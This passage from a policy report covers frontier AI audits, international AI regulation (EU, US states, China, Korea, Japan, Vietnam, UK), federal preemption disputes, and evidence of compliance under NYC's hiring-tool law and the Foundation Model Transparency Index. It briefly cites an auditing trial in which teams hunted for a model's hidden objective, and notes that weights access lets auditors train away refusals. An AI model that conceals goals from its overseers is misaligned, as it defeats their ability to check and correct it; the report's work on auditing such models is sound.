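| Outputs only | Ask questions and read the answers | That a failure exists, if one of the questions triggers it | How the model would respond to questions nobody tried |
| Internals | Retrain the model, inspect its calculations, use the weights to search for harmful prompts | What the model could do if somebody removed its safeguards | Whether the company followed its own procedures |
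| Documents and staff | Read plans, test records and messages; interview people | Whether the company did what it promised, and why | How the model behaves beyond the company's own tests |

If a model refuses every hacking task, an auditor who sees only its outputs can't tell whether it is capable of them. An auditor with the weights can train away the refusals using a few hundred examples, then run the tasks again. In Anthropic's trial, described earlier, only the team limited to queries failed to find the model's hidden objective, which supports Casper and colleagues' argument that query access is not enough.

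An audit of whether a company kept its promises depends most on access to documents and staff. Even a skilled technical team that spent a month attacking the model would not learn that the company's screening software approved customers without checking them at weekends.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) turned these differences into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage leads AVERI, the institute whose policy director praised the FRONTIER Act. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. The highest is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a baseline for frontier developers generally and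 the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The upper levels would need methods that don't exist yet, such as a reliable way to prove what data went into a training run.

The Illinois act sets no minimum depth for audits, so two developers could both publish clean reports after audits of very different rigour. An auditor could help readers by stating an assurance level in the methods section.

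### Testing a model without seeing its weights

Developers are reluctant to give outsiders the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Auditors have a secret of their own to protect, since a developer that sees the test questions in advance can train on them. The protected processors described earlier, which sign a statement of the software they are running, can keep both secrets. A test could go like this:

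1. The developer and the auditor agree on a testing program and record its hash.
2. The processor loads the program and signs its hash. Both sides check the signature.
3. The developer sends the program a key to the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it a key to the encrypted questions.
4. Inside protected memory, the program decrypts both, calculates the hash of the weights and runs the test.
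5. It releases the scores and the hash of the weights, signs them, and erases everything else.

The auditor learns how this exact model performed without ever holding the weights, and the developer never sees the questions. The scores can't be used to leak the model either, because 10,000 scores of four bytes each take up 40 kilobytes, while the weights in the example take up 400 gigabytes, ten million times as much.

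The auditor still has to check that customers get the model with that hash. A fixed test program also limits the auditor, because an expert who notices a strange answer will want to ask a follow-up question that the program doesn't include. The two sides can agree to let the auditor type questions during the test or retrain the model inside the protected memory. The method depends on the chip's security, so a flaw in the processor could expose both the weights and the questions.

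### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

A developer chooses and pays its auditor and can replace it the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out, as proof that a false report can destroy an auditor. But that penalty came too late to protect Enron's investors. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services, and the firm kept approving the books until investors had lost billions.

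The United States responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the lead partner on each audit to rotate after five years, and created a regulator, the PCAOB, to inspect the auditors' work. These inspections still uncover problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. In 2023 the PCAOB found that in nearly half the audits it inspected, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors pick many risky audits, so the share for all audits is probably lower.

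The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 37, an auditor must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, must not sell it any for 12 months afterwards, and may audit it for no more than ten consecutive years. Illinois has none of these rules. A developer that wants its report to be credible could adopt them voluntarily, and the auditor could disclose all its income from the developer.

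Illinois could also make developers pay for audits without letting them choose the auditors. Its act already charges large developers a share of the state's administrative costs. If legislators let a state agency use such fees to appoint and pay auditors, a developer could no longer dismiss a strict one. The drawback is that the agency would have to choose good auditors despite having little AI expertise.

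### Few auditors and no settled standards

Only a few companies build frontier models, so the number of audits is small. But few people can judge a dangerous-capability test, and many of them work for the developers or hope to. Large accounting firms did most of the first DSA audits, whose reports came out in late 2024, and specialists did some of the others. Illinois will probably see the same mix, since it allows auditors to contract with experts. An engineer who left a developer last year and still holds its shares shouldn't audit that developer, but firms will be tempted to make exceptions because there are so few experts.

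The lack of standards is a bigger problem. DSA auditors often had to use definitions and benchmarks supplied by the platforms, because the law doesn't say what counts as a diligent risk assessment, for example. A company is unlikely to fail an audit if it writes both the promises and the criteria for judging them. Illinois auditors will face the same problem wherever a framework is vague. They can at least publish their criteria, so that readers can compare how strictly different auditors interpreted similar promises.

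Waiting for perfect standards would probably be a mistake. American law began requiring audits of companies that sold shares to the public in the 1930s, when auditing standards were thin. In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million of stock and customer debts. Its auditors had relied on documents and never visited the warehouses. Auditors soon made it standard practice to inspect stock in person and confirm debts with customers. AI auditors can adopt similar direct checks before they have a scandal of their own, for example by hashing the weights on the live servers instead of relying on documents.

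### Security and false comfort

Every auditor with access is another person a spy or criminal could bribe or hack. Financial auditors have long handled secrets that could move share prices, bound by confidentiality rules and the threat of prosecution for insider trading. But stolen model weights could do far more harm than a leaked profit figure, so the on-site reading rooms that Illinois permits are reasonable.

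Security rules can also undermine an audit if they stop auditors from keeping notes. Without notes, auditors can't defend their conclusions a year later, and nobody can check their work. Financial auditors in the United States must keep their working papers for seven years. An AI auditor could leave its papers in locked storage at the developer's office and keep a hash of each one, which would show whether anyone had altered them. The FRONTIER Act has a useful rule that would require licensed verifiers to describe in their reports any material limit on their access.

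The EU's Digital Services Act limits what companies can hide from regulators better than Illinois law does. A platform may redact the public version of its audit report, but it must send the full report to the European Commission and its national regulator and explain the redactions. If Illinois officials see only what the developer chooses to show them, they can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

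An audit can give false comfort. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. Investors had trusted the accounts partly because a famous firm had signed them. An AI audit could mislead people more easily, because the public may take "audited" to mean "safe". The Illinois auditor checks only whether the company did what the law and its own framework required, so a company with a weak framework can easily pass.

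DSA auditors reduce this risk by giving a separate conclusion on each duty, which makes it harder to hide one serious failure among many successes. A platform whose report isn't fully positive has a month to say how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it won't. The Commission also still investigates platforms itself, as it did with X before fining it €120 million in December 2025.

Illinois auditors could copy the duty-by-duty format, since nothing in the act prevents it, and state at the top of the report that they didn't judge whether the model is safe. A developer that advertises a clean audit as proof that its model can't cause a catastrophe may break the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

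## Releasing the same model in several jurisdictions

A company that releases one model worldwide has to satisfy governments that require different evidence at different times and disagree about which dangers matter. For example, an audit report written for Illinois is not enough to release a chatbot in China, where officials test the product themselves before the public can use it.

### Documents, promises and permission

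The EU relies mainly on documents that companies keep for regulators. Companies will tell officials things in confidence that they would never publish, but everyone else then depends on a small office to read the files and act on them. American states rely on companies to write their own public commitments. Anyone can compare those commitments with what a company does, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI, but violations are hard to find when a company promises little. China requires companies to file with the government and pass its tests before the public gets access. This lets officials stop a bad release, but outsiders cannot check the officials' work because officials publish neither their tests nor the names of companies that struggle with them.

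*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU and American approaches have the same core: a safety framework, some publication of it, risk assessment and risk reduction. They differ mostly in scope, with the EU covering more models, more kinds of risk and more kinds of harm.

### How a Chinese filing works

China's filing system began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what appears in a news feed. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) calls it one of the earliest experiments in regulating AI. Rules for generative AI followed in 2023. They apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, in practice nearly every chatbot or image generator open to the public.

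Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced the procedure together from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024:

1. The company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It gives its name, the type of service and algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it intends to make public. This step is largely a formality.
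2. It carries out a security assessment of its training data and the model's answers.
3. It makes a second, separate filing for generative AI. This includes the assessment, the user agreement, the rules its data labellers followed, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. It gives officials test accounts. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
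5. The CAC accepts the filing and adds the service to a public list.

Lawyers told Bit Wise that the procedure kept changing and varied between companies. But the two filings remain in place, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

In China, a business that builds an app on someone else's filed model registers with its local regulator and normally avoids a new review of how the model was trained, according to *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* by AppInChina, a firm that sells help with filings. The app must display the model's name and the filing or registration number.

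By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These totals include only successful filings and registrations. A company cannot formally fail, because it can always change the model and try again, but it can go a long time without succeeding.

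Most companies base their assessment on a national standard that took effect in November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, contains the standard's thresholds. A company must reject any data source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. It needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all of them. It also needs another 500 questions, on subjects such as China's political system and history, to check that the model does not refuse too often.

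Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values", including subversion of the state, and nine concern discrimination. None of the 31 specifically addresses a model that helps to build a biological weapon or escapes human control, the main concerns of the American frontier laws. The company runs these tests itself or hires someone to run them. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that passing them is necessary but not sufficient, because officials then run their own tests.

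Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that lawyers have observed many firms merely registering their assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argues that officials treat filing as a licence by withholding acceptance until they are satisfied. Sheehan's description fits public chatbots better, because a company that needs an official's approval to launch one effectively needs a licence.

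Enforcement against products that skip the process is harder to judge. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. That is over six times the number of entries on both official lists, so most cannot have been on either, though some may not have needed to be. China still has no general AI statute, but in July its planning agency called for faster work on one.

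### South Korea, Japan, Vietnam and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must label generated content and tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring and loan decisions. High-impact systems also need risk management, human oversight and, as far as technically possible, an explanation of their results and an outline of their training data. Developers of the most advanced systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

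The maximum fine under the Korean law is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A developer that neglected its risk assessment would be fined only if it then disobeyed an order to correct the problem. For now, the law influences developers mainly through guidance and large companies' desire to stay on good terms with the ministry.

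Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines. It calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, lists Japan as a "soft law" country that requires no filing before launch. Japanese copyright, privacy and consumer laws still apply to AI products.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, is closer to the EU's. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk and must notify the science ministry before releasing a medium-risk or high-risk system. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment before release. Outside certification is compulsory only for systems on a government list, and providers of other high-risk systems may assess themselves or hire an assessor. Most systems already in use when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply,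 but those in health, education and finance have until September 2027.

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Existing regulators apply existing law, so the ICO would handle a complaint about personal data in the hiring tool, and equality law would cover discrimination. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only by agreement with the developers.

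| Duty | EU | US states | China | South Korea | Japan | Vietnam | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | Public summary; more to regulators | Public summary in California | Source records, checked in the assessment | Outline, for high-impact systems | None | Technical file, for high-risk systems | None specific to AI |
| Safety framework | For models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers publish one; Illinois from 2028 | Safety measures, checked in the assessment | Risk management for the largest systems | Voluntary | Risk management for high-risk systems | Voluntary |
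| Release report | Confidential, for models with systemic risk | Public, for frontier models | Public listing only | Risk results go to the ministry | None | None | None |
| Filing before release | Notice for models with systemic risk; registration of most high-risk systems from December 2027 | Developer's statement in New York from 2027 | Yes, for public generative services | None | None | Notice for medium- and high-risk systems | None |
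| Audit or outside test | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | Yearly in Illinois from 2028 | Officials test the service | None | None | Certification of listed systems | Voluntary tests |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for most breaches | Up to $1 million under the frontier laws, $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | Suspension; fines under other laws | Up to 30 million won | None | Fines set by decree | Those in existing laws |

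### The dispute over one American rule

American AI rules could be quite different in a few years. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to discourage state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order did not displace any state law by itself, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains; only a court or Congress can do that.

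The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once in 2025. In July, after Colorado had repealed the law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no power to override state law. In late November, it was still unclear whether the Justice Department's task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President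 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress could settle the matter with a statute. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" covered everything a developer does before deployment, so state rules on chatbots and other uses would have survived. The draft's federal duties on safety frameworks and audits would also have lapsed after three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office expected the draft to override California's AB 2013 and part of its watermarking law, and to "federalize" the three states' frontier laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible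 Innovation called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has a narrower override that covers only new state duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed keeping any state law that protects people more than the federal one, an approach called floor preemption. Democrats take control of the House in January, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill must also survive a possible veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as an opening for a modest compromise.

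Under a federal floor, it would be difficult to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a developer earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI in three years. Illinois would require an audit, but the FRONTIER Act would not, because the developer has spent less than $1 billion. For the laboratory in the earlier example, which has high spending and little revenue, the FRONTIER Act would require an audit and Illinois would not. A judge could call either law stronger, so the federal statute would have to specify whether to compare whole laws, single duties or their effects on each company.

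The main argument for one national rule is the cost of complying with different state laws, but this argument is weak for frontier laws. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, the executive order rests on the premise that complying with a "patchwork" of state laws hinders innovation, especially at start-ups. Obernolte and Trahan add that AI's risks cross state lines and that protection should not depend on someone's zip code. However, California, New York and Illinois copied so much of their frontier laws from one another that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) recommends a single compliance programme for all three, and OpenAI has already published a framework designed to fit them. Start-ups are also mostly exempt from the heavier duties. State rules on hiring, lending and chatbots differ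 much more, but both federal bills would leave most of them in place.

CSIS makes the opposite case, that states are useful testing grounds. The strictest proposals, such as California's SB 1047, failed, while milder ones became law and gave Congress a model. This argument also has a weakness, since three nearly identical laws make a poor experiment. The Illinois audit would be a better test, but nobody would learn whether it works if Congress overrode it before 2028.

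### One evidence file

Whatever Congress decides, a company can save a lot of work by keeping one evidence file and writing every country's documents from it. Each entry should hold a single fact, its evidence, the hash of the checkpoint it describes, the person responsible and a list of who may see the entry. A result such as "the model completed 58 of 100 hacking tasks" belongs in the file, while a judgement under a particular law, such as "the risk is acceptable", belongs in the document written for that law.

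Suppose the company records that training took 1.04 × 10^26 operations. The EU's form requires two significant figures, so the company reports 1.0 × 10^26 to the AI Office. An employee who prepared the American or Korean documents from that form could not tell whether the model had crossed the 10^26 threshold. Staff should therefore copy figures from the evidence file and never from a document written for another regulator.

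One entry for a licensed archive of news articles can serve several readers. In the EU's public summary, the company only has to disclose that it licensed some text from rightsholders, and California's summary requires much the same. The AI Office can ask how the company obtained the rights. The Chinese standard requires a valid contract, the supplier's assurances about the data's source, quality and safety, and a record that the company reviewed them. If the company collects the evidence for the Chinese standard when it licenses the archive, it can also complete both summaries and answer the AI Office.

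The company should also save every document it sends, with the date, the recipient and the version of each fact it contains. When someone corrects a fact, the software can list the documents that need correcting. CSIS found that most frameworks require companies to keep such records for the life of the model plus five years, while the EU requires ten, so a company that keeps a single file must keep it until the later period ends.

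### Where the shared file breaks down

Shared facts do not help when two laws require different information. The hiring tool is high-risk in the EU and high-impact in South Korea, but the American frontier laws do not cover it, and a version sold only to employers might not need the Chinese generative AI filing. The company's hacking tests would fill pages of its American system card but contribute almost nothing to a Chinese application, and the company would have to write most of the 2,000 Chinese questions from scratch.

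The model itself may also differ between jurisdictions. If Chinese officials ask for different answers and the company retrains the model to provide them, the company has to record where the two versions diverged. It also has to repeat the safety tests on the Chinese version, because training a model to avoid political subjects may change how it behaves on other subjects.

Translation causes mistakes that are harder to notice. The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security", which many companies assign to different teams. The standard's own English title uses "security", while CSET chose "safety" because the text is mostly about preventing accidents. Another term, 境外 (*jìngwài*), is translated as "foreign" but includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A company that listed Hong Kong newspapers as domestic data would unintentionally give regulators a false answer. The file should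 keep the original legal term beside each translation.

Confidentiality rules in different jurisdictions can conflict directly. EU officials must protect a company's secrets, but their duty does not bind a Chinese regulator or an American court. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had hired outside agencies to run some of its tests, so a company may not know who is using its test accounts. One government can also forbid what another requires. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive blocking non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Read literally, the directive would have stopped most AI Office staff from testing the models, which the AI Act gives the Office power to do from August.

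An honest disclosure in one place can create liability in another. If the company names a dataset in its EU training summary, an author in New York can cite the summary in a copyright suit. The FTC's proposed statement would create a sharper conflict. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC warns companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws. If a state law requires the toolmaker to prevent discrimination against older applicants, adjusting its rankings to comply might satisfy the state but draw FTC scrutiny. The toolmaker's best defence would be to tell customers about the adjustment, since a change they know about is unlikely to deceive them.

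The documents a company gives to different governments will eventually be compared in a lawsuit or an audit, so the company can't tell each government only what suits it. One lawyer should read all the documents before the model is released and look for statements that would cause trouble in another jurisdiction. The lawyer can reword them or ask a regulator for confidential treatment, but should not remove a fact that the law requires.

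### Holding back a release

Some companies avoid these conflicts by releasing a product later in some places, or not at all. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024, but didn't clear China's process until July 2026, reportedly with Baidu and Alibaba as partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). That registration covered iPhones, and registration for tablets and laptops followed in November. Apple planned its first Chinese consumer release for December, more than two years after the US launch (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops*).

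Missing documents can also delay a European launch. Google postponed the EU release of its Bard chatbot in June 2023, after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received an assessment of the privacy risks. The delay lasted about a month and benefited European users, because Bard launched with more information for them and a way to object to Google's use of their data.

In 2024, Meta excluded individuals and companies based in the EU from its licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that can interpret images, after complaining about Europe's "unpredictable" regulation. Europeans could still use products that other companies built with the model. A licence also does little to stop people from using a model once its weights are online.

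The US export directive shows that a company might not control where its model is released. Anthropic has since published an EU training summary for Fable 5.1, which suggests the restriction had ended or narrowed by then.

Withholding a whole model from one American state is rarely practical, because customers travel and businesses operate nationally, but removing a single feature is easier. Starting in August 2026, Minnesota bans AI tools that undress people in photographs, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds, but a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The EU now also bans systems that make such images without consent, so a company selling in both places has little reason to keep the feature anywhere.

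A company that wants to launch everywhere at once should start with the slowest approval. If the Chinese filing takes five months and the company updates its model every month, the rest of the world will be five versions ahead by the time officials accept the version they tested. The company can delay the release everywhere, or give Chinese users the older model and keep maintaining it. The second option requires enough staff to fix security flaws in both versions, and an evidence file that shows which users had which version on any given day.

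## Checking whether the rules have changed what companies do

A transparency law can fail in three ways. Companies may not publish what it requires, what they publish may be false or useless, and even good documents may leave their conduct unchanged. The frontier laws and the AI Act's rules for models are too new for a proper test of all three. New York City has required audits of hiring tools since July 2023, so researchers have had more time to study the results.

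### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote in the city. They may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The auditor must be independent, and fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

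The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool passes 30% of men and 20% of women:

0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

US regulators usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination worth investigating. Local Law 144 makes employers publish their ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer could post 0.67 and keep using the tool. The New York audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not reveal whether the ranking tool in the hiring example marked down applicants over 50.

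For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. In October and November 2023 they checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Eleven employers had published both. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Of the 267 employers with New York jobs open at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

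### Why silence is hard to interpret

The figures do not show that about 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and a job seeker has no formal way to challenge that decision.

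When an employer has no visible audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is violating the law or exempt from it. The employer might not use the kind of tool the law covers, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might never have heard of the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have sent its notices by email. It might also have an audit but be keeping it private, or have posted it on an obscure page. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation.

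The number of employers the law covers is unknown. Fourteen audits would mean 70% compliance if 20 of the 267 employers with New York jobs used a covered tool, but only 7% if 200 did. Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Published audits can therefore understate how common bad results are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a bad result. If the other 60 all publish and only two of the 40 do, about 3% of the published audits will show a problem.

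Employers have a financial reason to behave this way. One violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500 in city fines, while a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.67 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students started searching. It did not respond to the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

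Even the posted audits were of little use to job seekers. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without finding one. None of the 13 different audit reports included enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply. Employers left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups concerned each made up less than 2% of the data, and many of these groups were indigenous. The city also lets employers pool data with others that use the same software, so readers may learn little about one company's own applicants from a published ratio.

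The law did change one employer's conduct. In its reply, the employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, in order to comply. Whether this helped applicants is unknown, because the law doesn't require audits of the human recruiters who make the decisions instead.

### What the city's own checks found

The city could have found out which silent employers were covered, since a regulator can ask questions that a student can't. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline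 told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. The department had taken the 32 names from lists of employers that had already published something, so its review covered only companies that had made some effort to comply.

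The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. That defence is unconvincing because most telephone complaints are misrouted. The department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, note that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the possible violations the comptroller had found.

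A short yearly filing would solve much of the problem. Every employer above a certain size could list the screening software it uses and explain why it considers any of those tools exempt. Researchers would then know how many employers should have an audit, and inspectors could check a sample of the claimed exemptions.

The same difficulty affects the frontier laws. If a developer releases a model without a transparency report, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law or was exempt because it trained the model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold shows this is a practical problem. Developers could remove the doubt by stating publicly, in one line, whether each model is above or below the threshold, which would reveal very little to competitors.

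### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best yearly record of what AI developers publish is an academic scorecard whose 2024 figures supported the California Report. The next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names the five main sources of its licensed data. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, its properties and release, and its effects once in use. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six that did not. They then let companies respond before finalizing the scores.

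The average was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney scored 14. These were the falls for six well-known developers:

| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025, in points |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

The drop in the average exaggerates the change in behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses different indicators from the previous edition, several of them stricter. It also added companies that had never taken part, some of which scored badly. The new companies don't account for the whole drop, since the six companies in the table lost 15.5 points on average, but the stricter indicators might account for a good part of that loss.

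Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The rise in 2024 also needs careful interpretation, because that was the year the researchers first asked companies for reports, and the companies responded by making new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Those requests evidently worked that year, but the effect didn't last, which is an argument for a legal duty to disclose.

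Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and the models' effect on the economy. They published many test results but often didn't describe their methods in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or training on the answers.

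New laws fill only some of these gaps. The EU's training summaries and California's AB 2013 cover training data, but developers give the EU their computing figures in confidence. Neither the EU nor the three frontier states require developers to publish how people use their models. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, reviewed 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* and found uneven progress on this subject. It warned that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour confidential disclosure.

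The index can't yet show what effect the laws have had. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) bases its scores on models including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3. All three came out before the EU's duties for new models began in August 2025, and months before SB 53 took effect. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The 2025 scores are therefore most useful as a baseline for later editions, and no 2026 edition has appeared on the project's website.

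### What a grade for a document can show

One research team scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored 34%. A framework with that score could still comply fully with SB 53, because the law sets no standard of quality.

A high grade would be just as easy to misread, because a company can write an excellent framework and ignore it. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that publication alone can't show whether promised safeguards exist, because many of the relevant details are confidential and take an expert to interpret. The grades for EU training summaries have the same limit. They measure how informative a summary is, but nobody outside the company can check it against the training data.

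Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the text of SB 53 with ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship. It found only partial or vague alignment and called the law "foundational but limited". The analysis assesses the law's requirements, not whether companies comply with them.

Some critics think such grades reward the wrong thing. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that knowing what is in a dataset won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind it stay hidden. A novelist couldn't learn from a list of crawled websites, for instance, whether an engineer had flagged a pirated collection and a manager had decided to keep it, which a court would want to know.

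*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) suggests starting from the decision a document is meant to inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it. They cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models, which described cases such as a system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. A security team or a rival developer can look for the same pattern in its own logs. By this standard, a specific account of one case may be more useful than a long system card written for no particular audience.

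### SB 53 after its first year

Two think tanks with different politics reviewed the American frontier AI laws in the autumn of 2026, and both support starting with disclosure. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues that mandatory disclosure holds developers to their safety commitments. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment put more weight on what the government learns and can use in later policy.

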